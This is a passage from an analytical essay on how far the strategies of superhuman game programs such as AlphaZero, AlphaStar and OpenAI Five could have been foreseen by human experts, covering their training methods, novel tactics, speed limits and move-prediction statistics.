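*Game Changer* devotes a chapter to the rook's pawn. Suppose White pushes this pawn to h6, two squares from the far end of the board, while the black king stands in the corner behind its own pawns. The white pawn attacks g7, one of the few squares the king might need to escape. The pawn may not win anything for a long time, but Black has to watch for checkmate in every line of play, even late in the game, when a king would normally be safe in the open. Pete notes that Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers trained separately, also learned to place lone advanced pawns in the enemy position. This makes it less likely that AlphaZero developed the habit by chance, though Leela used the same training method and might share its biases.

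Some of AlphaZero's moves seem to have had no precedent. Sadler said of a series of sacrifices it played in one game with Black, "I don't think I've ever seen a tactic like this". The clearest break with human theory came in shogi. Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles, said that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, which goes against shogi theory and looks dangerous, and still kept control of the game.

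Kasparov was pleased to find a style like his own. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (Kasparov, 2018), he argued that programs usually reflect the prejudices of the people who write them, but that AlphaZero programs itself, so its style "reflects the truth". That claim is too strong, because AlphaZero learned what works against copies of itself. The public also saw it play only against Stockfish, which undervalued long-term compensation and so was vulnerable to this kind of sacrifice. The published games came partly from Sadler's list of favourites, while more than four in five games of the 2018 match were draws. But Sadler and Regan had analysed thousands of games, and Sadler found the same style across a wide range of openings and positions, so it was probably not just an effect of picking the best games.

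### What AlphaZero rediscovered

AlphaZero also rediscovered much of what people already knew about chess. Silver and colleagues took the twelve openings that each appeared more than 100,000 times in a database of human games and checked how often AlphaZero chose them in training. AlphaZero found all twelve on its own and played each frequently at some stage.

This test favoured human theory. A list of popular human openings cannot reveal a good opening that people have neglected, and the test counts an opening as rediscovered even if AlphaZero later gave it up. Klein notes that AlphaZero played the French Defence less as training went on and did not favour the King's Indian either, while the English Opening and the Queen's Gambit remained common. AlphaZero's training therefore counts more against the French than for it, although a program may drop an opening that is only slightly worse than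 another.

The best evidence of agreement is the position AlphaZero reached most often. There are about 119 million ways to play the first three moves on each side. McGourty reports that after four hours of training, and again after nine, the most common position in AlphaZero's games was the Berlin Defence (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6). Vladimir Kramnik had used this opening when he took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, and top players had relied on it ever since.

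AlphaZero's openings matched human play less closely in shogi than in chess. Silver and colleagues report that it often played one of the two most common human shogi openings but rarely played the other, departing from it on the first move.

In Go, AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several joseki, the corner sequences that players memorise and professionals regard as fair to both sides. It played them for a while during training, then dropped some in favour of variations that professionals had not used. It also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners meet ladders, which are simple chases across the board, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in its training.

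McGrath and colleagues found that human players began with a narrow choice of first moves and broadened it over time, while AlphaZero began with a broad choice and narrowed it. This may be because people vary their openings partly to surprise each other, whereas a program that plays itself gains nothing from surprise and can settle on whatever scores best. By examining the network, they also found that AlphaZero, like most beginners, first judged positions mainly by material and gave weight to king safety and mobility only later.

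AlphaZero mostly confirmed human theory on openings and the general principles of chess. Without studying human games, it arrived at many of the good first moves that people had found over centuries of play. The Russian grandmaster Ian Nepomniachtchi thought that in ordinary positions AlphaZero would also suggest similar moves to the chess engines Stockfish and Komodo. Human theory was much less reliable about trade-offs, such as how many pawns an attack is worth or how long a player can wait to win them back. Peter Heine Nielsen, who helped the world champion Magnus Carlsen prepare for his matches, said he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess, and that now he knew. He and Nepomniachtchi can both be right, because a player who agrees with theory on 35 moves out of 40 can still seem very unlike a human if the other five include a knight sacrifice.

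### What grandmasters adopted

In December 2017, Doggers asked eight leading players what they would pay to be the only one with access to AlphaZero. Vachier-Lagrave said it would easily be worth seven figures, and Karjakin offered $100,000. Nepomniachtchi wouldn't have paid much. Fabiano Caruana didn't expect it to change his results much, because a well-prepared player still has to play good moves at the board. Nakamura thought it wouldn't change his approach at all.

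DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but it published 210 of its games in 2018, and players could get similar advice from Leela Chess Zero on their own computers. Over the next few years, grandmasters began to push their rook's pawns earlier and more often, and Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced his play. AlphaZero's share of this change is hard to separate from Leela's, since players saw only a few hundred of AlphaZero's games but could consult Leela every day. Neither program could give players the calculation needed to make a long-term sacrifice work, and a player who copies the sacrifice without it may end up a piece down.

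Other engines also caught up. In 2018 Kaufman thought that AlphaZero would probably lose a match against Stockfish 10, which came out shortly before the results of the 1,000-game match. Nobody could test this, because AlphaZero played no more public matches. In the final of the 2019 engine championship, which used some openings from AlphaZero's matches, Stockfish beat AllieStein, an engine with a neural network, by 14 wins to 5 with 81 draws. Sadler's *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes powerful attacks on the king by Stockfish, which still relied on features that people had chosen. A program therefore didn't need to learn from scratch to play attacking chess.

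Since 2020 Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which its developers have trained partly on data from Leela, an engine modelled on AlphaZero. It still searches far more positions than AlphaZero did, and it has won every main event of the two leading engine competitions since 2020. Its combination of fast search and learned evaluation has largely erased the contrast spectators noticed in 2017 between Stockfish's focus on material and AlphaZero's willingness to sacrifice pieces.

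## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: new strategies, speed and human counterplay

Quick hands are no advantage in chess and Go because the players take turns. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol even though one of its developers was placing its stones. StarCraft II and Dota 2 continue while the players think, so a program that clicks faster or more accurately than any person might win with an ordinary plan. Its victory would then be predictable from its speed or accuracy, as a calculator's would be in a multiplication contest, and would not depend on unforeseen strategies.

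### What AlphaStar took from human games

AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games from players ranked in the top 22 per cent. Vinyals and colleagues then refined it on 16,000 games won by some of the best players. Before it had played any training games against itself, AlphaStar was already better than 84 per cent of ranked players.

Self-play alone would probably have missed many of StarCraft's strategies. Suppose a program has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will lose more games at first because it doesn't know how to use them. It could discover that aircraft are good only by happening on a precise sequence of thousands of actions, so it goes back to ground units. A program trained to imitate human players can already use both passably.

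The developers also trained AlphaStar to retain what it had learned from human games. They penalised it when its action probabilities strayed from those of the network trained to imitate human players. In some training games, they also rewarded it for following a human build order, the sequence of a player's first 20 units and buildings. They tested the penalty and reward on a smaller scale, using ratings based on games between programs, where a program that never acts scores 0.

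| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Learned without any human games | 149 |
| StarCraft II's built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then games against other versions | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for straying | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Playing against other versions of itself added only 84 points to what AlphaStar had gained from imitation when it was free to move away from human strategies. Requiring it to keep drawing on those strategies added another 520. AlphaStar's new strategies therefore came from human ones much more than AlphaZero's did.

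### Why plain self-play goes in circles

No army in StarCraft beats every other army. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the October results, illustrates this with three units. Roughly speaking, Immortals (heavy ground machines) beat Stalkers. Void Rays beat Immortals because they fly and Immortals can't shoot upwards. Stalkers, which can shoot upwards, beat Void Rays.

Suppose the current version of a program builds only Stalkers. A copy trained to beat it will learn to build Immortals, the next copy will learn to build Void Rays, and the one after that will return to Stalkers. Each version beats the one before it nearly every time, so the program seems to improve steadily, but the fourth version is no better than the first.

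An obvious remedy is to train against all earlier versions, so that the program has to cope with Stalkers, Immortals and Void Rays. But it would waste most of its games on old versions that it always beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore chose hard opponents more often. If x is the program's chance of beating an opponent, that opponent gets a weight of

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Take p = 2 and three opponents that the program beats 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so they get 1, 28 and 71 per cent of the games. An opponent that always loses gets none.

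The league's main agents, one for each race, would eventually play people and had to be good against everybody. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that no member of the league could handle. An exploiter doesn't have to be a good player overall. A reckless early attack that beats the main agent but loses to everyone else is still useful, because the main agent must then learn to stop it. When a main exploiter succeeded or ran out of time, the developers reset it to the imitator and its training started again.

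Twelve programs trained this way for 44 days, producing almost 900 frozen versions. In the small-scale tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

Someone predicting results from ratings alone can also miss the problem that exploiters are meant to solve, which is that a program may lose often to particular opponents. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519 in the same tests, almost as high as the developers' mixture of self-play and games against hard past opponents. But its win rate against the past version that beat it most often averaged only 46 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the mixture.

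The finished league still contained cycles in which player A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70 per cent of the time. Among the Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million of these three-player cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. Ratings therefore predict results between main agents fairly well, but predict them poorly when an exploiter is involved.

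### Extra workers, lost Oracles and odd armies

The January announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), describes how the league's strategies changed over two weeks of training. Early versions favoured risky attacks in the first minutes, which players call "cheese". Later versions learned to survive these and turned to slower plans, such as building more workers than a base can fully employ, or sacrificing two Oracles (flying raiders) to disrupt the opponent's workers.

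AlphaStar built more workers than professionals were taught to build. A base normally has eight mineral fields, and each keeps two workers busy, so a third worker at the same field brings in much less. But the extra workers still bring in some minerals, replace those lost to a raid, and can start work at a new base as soon as it opens. An expert who sees AlphaStar do this can work out these reasons within a game or two. Nobody could have found them by inspecting the network, and AlphaStar may have kept the habit simply because versions that had it won more often.

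The Oracles are also easy to explain. They are a good trade if they reduce the opponent's income by more than they cost to build, even though a human would say the raid went slightly wrong. The unit mixes are harder to explain, because an army's value depends on what the opponent has, what he is about to build and how well the player can control the army.

Dario Wünsch, who lost to AlphaStar 5–0, said that it turned well-known strategies on their head and had shown him some he had never thought of. Grzegorz Komincz, who also lost 5–0, saw advanced moves and different strategies in almost every game, but in "a very human style of gameplay" that he hadn't expected. Diego Schwimer, another professional, called the gameplay of the October version "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of StarCraft's variety professionals had explored. The three may have had different things in mind. The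 penalty for straying from human play kept AlphaStar's individual actions close to human ones, while the league rewarded new ways of combining them.

Human players could copy AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers, because it takes no special skill, but the evidence that professionals did so is mostly anecdotal. Copying an unusual army is riskier for a player who cannot control it as AlphaStar did.

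### Ten wins, a loss and the public ladder

The January record was 10–0, but conditions in each five-game match helped the program. Wünsch normally plays Zerg and had to play Protoss, AlphaStar's only race at the time, though he still played it at Grandmaster level. Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, faced agents with an extra week of training. All ten games used the same map.

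Neither man could use what he learned in one game to win the next. Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019) reports that DeepMind picked five agents that it judged hardest to exploit and sent all five against Wünsch. If he had spotted a weakness in the first agent and prepared for it, his next opponent would still have been a different agent with different habits. A professional who plays the same human rival five times in an evening can get used to how that rival plays.

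Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* joked that Google had been too cowardly to play its winning matches in public. The camera version that Komincz beat live had trained for only seven days.

Komincz won by making the program repeat a mistake. He loaded two Immortals into a flying transport and kept threatening AlphaStar's base with them. Again and again, AlphaStar brought its whole army home, the transport flew off, and the army set out once more. A few defenders or a suitable aircraft would have dealt with the raids. While AlphaStar's army walked back and forth, Komincz built the force that won the game. A human opponent would probably have changed his response after the second or third raid. After his five earlier losses, Komincz had remarked how much of his own play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions, and in the live game he found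 reactions of AlphaStar's that he could exploit too.

The October version played all three races on the public server. The table shows its final 30 games with each race. The last column applies the server's rating formula to Wünsch, whose rating averaged 6,336. The formula gives him a winning chance of about Φ(rating gap/568), where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in TrueSkill.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Won | Lost | Wünsch's predicted chance against it |
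|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 5 | 54% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 12 | 69% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 12 | 81% |

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players but lost 29 of these 90 games. By the rating formula, Wünsch, who had lost 5–0 in December with his second-best race, would have been a slight favourite against the best of the three new agents. The figures are only a rough guide, because his rating presumably comes mostly from games with his usual race and the formula does not account for his help in developing the program.

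Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's results followed the rating formula about as closely as those of human players did. A forecaster who knew only the two players' ratings would have predicted the results well, however strange AlphaStar's strategies were. But its opponents had little chance to study it, because it played anonymously and the developers stopped an earlier round of testing when people began to recognise its account. Komincz, a professional player, said he could still see some of this version's weaknesses.

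### Did AlphaStar win by speed?

In the January games AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and it took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or reactions. Five days later DeepMind clarified that Wünsch's figure was so high partly because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's.

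Average click rates were a poor way to compare programs with human players. Many human clicks achieve nothing, because players repeat orders and switch between groups of units to stay alert, while a few seconds of fighting can decide the game. A program that clicks slowly for ten minutes and then directs every soldier separately during the battle can have a decisive advantage even if its average click rate is modest.

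DeepMind replied to concerns about AlphaStar's wider view of the map in those games by saying that the camera version had reached a rating above 7,000, almost as high as the version without a camera. But this rating came from an internal leaderboard of programs, and the only person to play the camera version in public beat it.

For the October version, the developers limited AlphaStar to the camera view and to 22 actions in five seconds. The game can count one of these actions as up to three, so the limit still allows bursts of nearly 800 actions a minute by the game's count. In practice, AlphaStar's rate stayed well below that of the fastest humans. The table shows effective actions per minute, which exclude most useless clicks. A peak is a rate that the player exceeds only 0.1 per cent of the time.

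| Race | AlphaStar's average | Human average | AlphaStar's peak | Human peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

The best evidence on speed comes from an experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, who trained versions of the program with different limits on actions per minute. At half the normal limit, the program's rating fell by only 4 points, from 1,540 to 1,536. Even at a tenth of the limit, about 26 actions a minute, it was rated 1,145, far above the built-in elite opponent. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392. The developers suggest that training without a limit mostly improves how the program handles small fights, so it learns fewer strategies. These ratings come from games against other programs, so they don't show how a slower AlphaStar would have done against people. But they make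 it unlikely that its strength came mainly from the speed of its actions.

The imitator played on the public server with the same camera, limit and mechanical precision as the final agents, but its average rating was 3,699, compared with about 6,050 for theirs. So the interface alone was not enough to reach Grandmaster. The difference came from what the final agents had learned, although that includes handling units in a fight as well as choosing a plan.

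AlphaStar still had some mechanical advantages. It could select any set of its units wherever they were, and could aim more accurately than a person at places outside the camera's view. Wünsch judged the October version fair and said its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He had lost to the earlier version and so could compare the two, but he was also a member of the team and an author of the paper.

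AlphaStar's strategy and speed sometimes contributed to the same win. In one game against Komincz, it sent a large army of Stalkers against his Immortals, which is normally a bad idea. The Stalkers attacked from several sides at once, and many of the damaged ones teleported out of range before they could die. An expert looking only at the two armies would have called the attack a mistake, and for any human player it would have been. It worked because AlphaStar could control the Stalkers so precisely. The objection that AlphaStar won through speed therefore largely holds for that game, although its strategy was also surprising.

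### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five had neither an imitator nor exploiters. It relied on the sheer amount of play, which came to about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months, according to OpenAI (2019). Berner and colleagues used the 20 per cent of games against past versions to keep it from forgetting how to beat different kinds of opponent. Each past version i had a quality score q, which set its chance p of being chosen:

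pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σ e^(qⱼ)

When the current program beat version i, that version's score fell by 0.01/(N·pᵢ), where N is the number of past versions. When the program lost, the score stayed the same. Versions that had become easy to beat therefore dropped out of the training, as they did in AlphaStar's league, but no player in the system searched for the program's weaknesses.

A game of Dota 2 involves so many decisions that a win says very little about which of them were good. The developers therefore rewarded useful events along the way, using their own knowledge of the game:

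| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |

The program lost reward when the other side gained some. Rewards other than the one for winning shrank by 40 per cent every ten minutes, so destroying a barracks, which had a base reward of 6, was worth 6 × 0.6², or about 2.2, at minute 20. Without this reduction, training would have concentrated on the late game, when heroes are powerful and everything happens faster.

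Another setting, called team spirit, determined how much the heroes shared their rewards. If one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 2. At a team spirit of 0.3, the hero who earned the points gets 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6, and each teammate gets 0.6. At 1, all five get 2. The developers raised the setting from 0.3 to 1 during training, because a hero has to learn which of its own actions work before its sacrifices can help the team.

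These rewards make it harder to say what OpenAI Five discovered for itself. Its relentless attacks on buildings, for example, were something its designers had chosen to reward. Berner and colleagues also trained a smaller version with rewards only for winning and losing. It learned to beat a hand-written program but seemed to play the early game less well, which is when the full version's pressure surprised people most.

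The developers wanted to use more than 17 heroes. They trained with up to 25 for several weeks, and the new heroes reached roughly the level of the top 5 per cent of players but improved too slowly to be ready for professionals. The restriction applied to both teams, so human opponents could not pick an unusual hero that the program had never encountered, as professionals normally do to upset a well-prepared team.

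### Buying back and spending early

OpenAI Five's most discussed tactic was the early buyback. A hero who dies in Dota 2 must wait to return, but the player can pay gold to bring it back at once, and then can't do so again for several minutes. Professionals usually save the buyback for late in the game, when the wait is long and losing one fight can mean losing the base. Player.One reports that OpenAI Five bought heroes back early against the world champions, OG, which kept up the pressure on them.

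The program had been making this choice for only four months. Until December 2018, a hand-written rule determined when it bought back. When the developers first switched abruptly from the rule to the network, the network chose worse than the rule had, and the rest of its play began to adapt to the bad buybacks. The switch worked when they made it gradually. So OpenAI Five could not have picked up the habit from human games, and training moved it away from its developers' own rule.

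An expert can explain the early buybacks. Gold saved for minute 50 is worthless if the game ends at minute 21, as the second game against OG did. An early buyback that keeps five heroes attacking four or five tired defenders may end the game before the late stage. The same reasoning explains why OpenAI Five readily used up items and slow-recharging abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity.

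However, the habit of buying back early may partly reflect how the program was trained. In the final stage of training, a reward 14 minutes away counted for only about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, which would make the program less likely to save. Its win over OG shows that early buybacks are compatible with very strong play, but not that people had been wrong to wait.

The program's strategy changed in other ways too. In 2018 it gave an unusual amount of early gold and experience to its support heroes, who normally leave these to their stronger teammates. This made the whole team ready to fight sooner. But as training went on, Berner and colleagues saw it concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as people do. A spectator who copied the earlier approach, assuming that a superior player had found a better strategy, would have adopted one that the program soon abandoned.

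Other differences between OpenAI Five and human teams lasted. OpenAI Five moved its heroes around the map much more often, and was willing to attack with a badly wounded hero when a person would retreat. Attacking with a wounded hero is harder to copy than buying back early, because it works only if the player can judge to within a blow or two who will die first. Showing that professionals copied the early buybacks would require counting buybacks before and after April 2019, and even that might mislead, since teams change their habits whenever an update changes the game.

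### How people beat OpenAI Five, and when they stopped

The program's record against strong teams divides sharply in the autumn of 2018:

| Date | Opponent | Result | Length of the games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 | 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 | 52:29, 45:44 |
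| October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 | |
| January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 | |
| February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 | |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | |

All five defeats took more than 35 minutes, while twelve of the fifteen wins took less than 32. According to Berner and colleagues, early versions of OpenAI Five looked for large group fights instead of gathering resources. They won quickly if the fights went well, but fell behind and couldn't recover if the other team avoided them. Opponents could therefore beat the program by avoiding early fights, collecting gold and winning slowly. This is a sound plan against any opponent that relies on early fights, and the professionals needed no special knowledge of neural networks to find it.

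Four days before the first game at The International, the developers had switched from several couriers to one. Couriers carry items from the shop to the heroes, so the change made constant healing harder. OpenAI attributed the defeats to too little training, bugs and leftover hand-written rules rather than to this change. The developers had also been adjusting the speed of learning by hand in the last days before the event, hoping for a sudden improvement. They later cited this as an example of what not to do.

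After OpenAI Five lost in August, OpenAI mostly just trained it for longer. The version that met OG had used eight times as much computing power as the August version and beat it in 99.9 per cent of games, though on an edition of Dota 2 that favoured the newer program. It had also learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. Two of its October wins took 48 minutes, so dragging out the game no longer guaranteed a human win.

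OG killed several of OpenAI Five's heroes about five minutes into the first game but lost after 38 minutes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* describes OpenAI Five's strong start to the second game, which turned into an unstoppable advance, with barracks falling from minute 17. OG had tried to exploit the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. But this was a show match without the usual rules for picking heroes, and Ramadani, in *OpenAI next TI champions?*, thought the players looked as if they were having fun. The two games are strong evidence that OpenAI Five could beat the champions, but much weaker evidence that it would have won a long series with a prize at stake.

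The developers therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to see whether anyone could find a reliable way to beat it. They knew that their earlier program for one-against-one games had been vulnerable to clever tricks. Altogether, 3,193 teams played OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 games and lost 42. Excluding abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99 per cent.

The 42 human wins came from 29 teams, so 13 were by teams that had already beaten OpenAI Five. We would expect this if a few teams had found a method that worked repeatedly, but also if a few were simply very good. The teams had only four days to look for a weakness, whereas researchers who later attacked Go programs used a computer to search for one.

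### Fast reactions and five identical players

Dota 2 players control one hero each, so the number of clicks matters less than in StarCraft and reaction speed matters more. OpenAI Five observed the game every fourth frame and acted on its previous observation, which gave it a reaction time of 167 to 267 milliseconds, averaging 217. People take about 250 milliseconds to respond to a simple signal in a laboratory. Berner and colleagues concede that people probably take longer during a game, when they don't know what signal to expect or where it will appear.

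The program also received all the available information at every step, while a person has to click on an enemy to see what it is carrying. The five heroes were controlled by copies of one network with almost the same view of the game, so each hero could respond to an ambush in the same instant and in a way that suited the other four. Human players have to talk to each other to coordinate like this. The developers were confident that none of these differences biased the comparison much, but they did not test this by having a handicapped version play against people.

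OpenAI's reply about reflexes rests on a change it made before the August 2018 match, when it raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds. It reported no visible change in how the program played, and attributed the program's strength to teamwork and coordination. This is an impression, not a measurement, and a human team can't coordinate the way identical copies of a program can.

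The defeats of 2018 are better evidence that fast reactions were not enough to win. The program that lost to paiN Gaming that August reacted about as fast as the one that later beat OG. After the OG match, Berner and colleagues also trained a new program from scratch in two months, with about a fifth of the computing power. It had the same reaction time, view of the game and 17 heroes as the program that beat OG, yet it won more than 98 per cent of the games between them, so players with identical reflexes can evidently differ greatly in skill.

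OpenAI Five may only have reacted well from moment to moment, without anything a person would call a plan. According to GamesBeat, OpenAI hoped to learn from the public games how much the program was making "macro-level decisions" and how much it relied on snap judgements. Berner and colleagues found some evidence that it looked further ahead. When they continued training with more weight on distant rewards, the program won more games, up to a horizon of 6 to 12 minutes, so it must have been able to use information about consequences that far ahead.

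They also trained small networks to predict, from the program's internal state, which buildings a hero would soon help destroy. In the opening game against OG, two of the program's heroes moved towards a tower, and the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. OG's heroes chased them away, and the probability fell back to zero. Someone reading the predictions would have known about the attack before OG did, but would have wrongly expected it to succeed.

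## How many of the moves could have been guessed

Go and chess players choose one move at a time from a known list, so we can count how many moves somebody guessed correctly. The simplest measure is the move-matching rate, which is how often a predictor's first choice is the move played. Someone who picked legal moves at random would score about 3 per cent in chess and 0.4 per cent in Go.

The matching rate doesn't show how badly a predictor missed. A shoulder hit with a prior of 1 in 10,000 counts as one miss, the same as a close second choice. Suppose two predictors each get 60 moves out of 100 right, and both gave each of those moves a probability of 70 per cent. On the other 40, the first gave 20 per cent to each move played, and the second gave only 1 per cent. The typical probability given to the move played, measured by the geometric mean over all 100 moves, is 42 per cent for the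 first predictor and 13 per cent for the second.

### Easy hits and harmless misses

A raw matching rate depends heavily on the positions. If a program makes 40 moves in a game and a spectator guesses 24 of them, the rate is 60 per cent. But if ten of the moves were forced, such as obvious recaptures, he probably guessed all ten. In that case, he guessed only 14 of the other 30, or 47 per cent.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, encountered this problem when he looked into accusations that Vladimir Kramnik had used an engine in his 2006 title match against Veselin Topalov. An honest player may agree with an engine very often in a game full of forced moves. In *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026), Regan calls a move forced if the engine rates the next-best move as catastrophically worse. More generally, he assumes that a strong player is more likely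 to find the best move when it is further ahead of the alternatives.

He turns this into a probability for every legal move. In its simple form, the model is

pᵢ = p₁^exp(βδᵢ)

where p₁ is the chance that the player chooses the engine's best move, δᵢ is how much worse the engine rates move i, and β is higher for players who notice such differences more reliably. The full version replaces βδᵢ with an expression fitted to games by players of each rating. Suppose there are three legal moves, and the exponents for the two inferior ones are 2 and 4. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which fixes p₁ at 57 per cent. The table also shows what happens if both gaps are three times as wide.

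| Position | Best move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| Gaps three times as wide | 81% | 19% | almost 0% |

The same player would match the engine's move 57% of the time in one kind of position and 81% in the other, so Regan compares a player's actual matches with the number the model projects for those positions and that rating.

Some misses are also harmless, because when two moves are equally good, an engine must still list one first, and the player may choose the other. Regan keeps a separate count that includes such moves. He also notes that engines change their first choice as they search deeper, so counting a move as a match if it was the first choice at any depth produces too many matches.

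Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) point out in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* that an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, so even a clear preference may mean little. They avoided the problem by using only chess endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. In these endgames, a move is a mistake only if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. If ten of twelve legal moves keep the win, a forecaster may have little idea which of the ten a perfect player will choose, but the player will win with any of them.

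### Predicting people

The largest body of evidence on guessing moves concerns networks that predict human players. AlphaGo's network for imitating human players correctly predicted 57 per cent of their moves, when the best figure from any other research group was 44.4 per cent. Silver and colleagues found that small improvements in this accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger.

A predicted move can be better than the one the player chooses. In one of the informal games in October 2015, Fan Hui did not play the reply that AlphaGo's search predicted, but in his post-game commentary he said he preferred that reply to his own move.

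The Maia project does similar work in chess. It trains programs to predict human moves at various skill levels, and later work models individual players' habits, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026). Such a model can predict a club player's mistakes, which an ordinary engine would not make. It is much less suited to predicting a superhuman program's moves, and will do so only where the program plays as people do.

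### Worse at predicting moves, better at winning

The AlphaGo Zero experiments separated skill at predicting human moves from skill at playing Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network on human games from the KGS server and others purely by self-play. They then measured how often each network's first choice matched the move a human had played.

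| Network | Online games (KGS) | Professional games |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 60.4% | 54.3% |
| Self-play, 3 days | not reported | 49.0% |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | not reported | 51.3% |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better than either self-play network. But with each network guiding a search, the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Similarly, merging the policy and value networks into one made the program slightly worse at predicting moves but about 600 Elo points stronger.

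The human-trained network also predicted professionals' moves less accurately than KGS players' moves. This comparison can't show whether that is because stronger players are harder to predict or because the network was trained on KGS games rather than professional ones.

The self-play networks were better at predicting who would win. On professional games, the average squared error was 0.177 for the network trained for three days, 0.180 for the larger self-play network and 0.207 for the human-trained one. Always giving both sides an even chance would score 0.25. Silver and colleagues write in one sentence that the human-trained network was better at this, but the errors they list show the opposite. The comparison was uneven because they gave results very little weight when training the human-trained network, to stop it from memorising them, but it still shows that a network can be worse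 than another at predicting moves and better at predicting results.

These tests measure how well a program predicts people, while the claim about stronger players concerns how well people predict the program. The rate of agreement is the same in both directions, however. If the larger self-play network's first choice matched the professional's move in 51.3 per cent of positions, then a professional who guessed his own move each time would have named the network's first choice equally often, which is very good with about 250 legal moves to choose from.

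Comparing the network's first choices with professionals' moves gives only a rough guide to how well professionals could forecast AlphaGo Zero. Forecasting could be harder than the comparison suggests, because the positions came from human games and AlphaGo Zero might steer its own games into less familiar ones. Its search could also overrule the network's first choice. But forecasting could also be easier, because the professionals were choosing moves to win rather than to predict a program's moves. Someone who had studied AlphaGo Zero's games could have allowed for its habits and might have guessed more of its moves.

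### What the network misses without search

AlphaGo Zero's network predicts AlphaGo Zero's moves, because it learned to match the move probabilities produced by the search. Silver and colleagues tested how well the network plays without search, always choosing the move with the highest probability.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
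| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played almost as well as the version of AlphaGo that beat a professional 5–0, but it was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 between the two. Nobody could check the formula at a gap this large, but the full program was clearly far stronger.

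So a network trained to predict the program's moves from millions of its games would lose to the program almost every time if it played its best guesses. Unlike RandomBlue, which draws its moves at random from a club player's forecast, the network always plays its first choice, and its forecasts are far better than the club player's. But the program's search still finds enough moves that the network overlooks to beat it.

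### How often people find the engine's move

None of the studies in this section asked people to forecast a superhuman program's moves before it played them. The nearest substitute comes from chess, where researchers can count how often players looking for the best move found the one that a far stronger engine rates highest.

Regan and Biswas's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015) reports that even beginners at chess find the best move more than 40 per cent of the time, because most positions are fairly clear-cut. Players rated about 2,700, among the best in the world, do much better, but their success depends on how soon a move's merits become visible.

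An engine searches in rounds, each a little deeper than the last, and revises its rating of every move as it goes. Some moves look good from the start, while others, such as sacrifices, look poor for many rounds and become the first choice only when the search is deep enough to show why they work. Tamal Biswas, then Regan's graduate student, devised a measure of this late rise. Players rated 2,700 found the best move 70 per cent of the time when its rating rose very little, but only 30 per cent of the time when it rose a lot.

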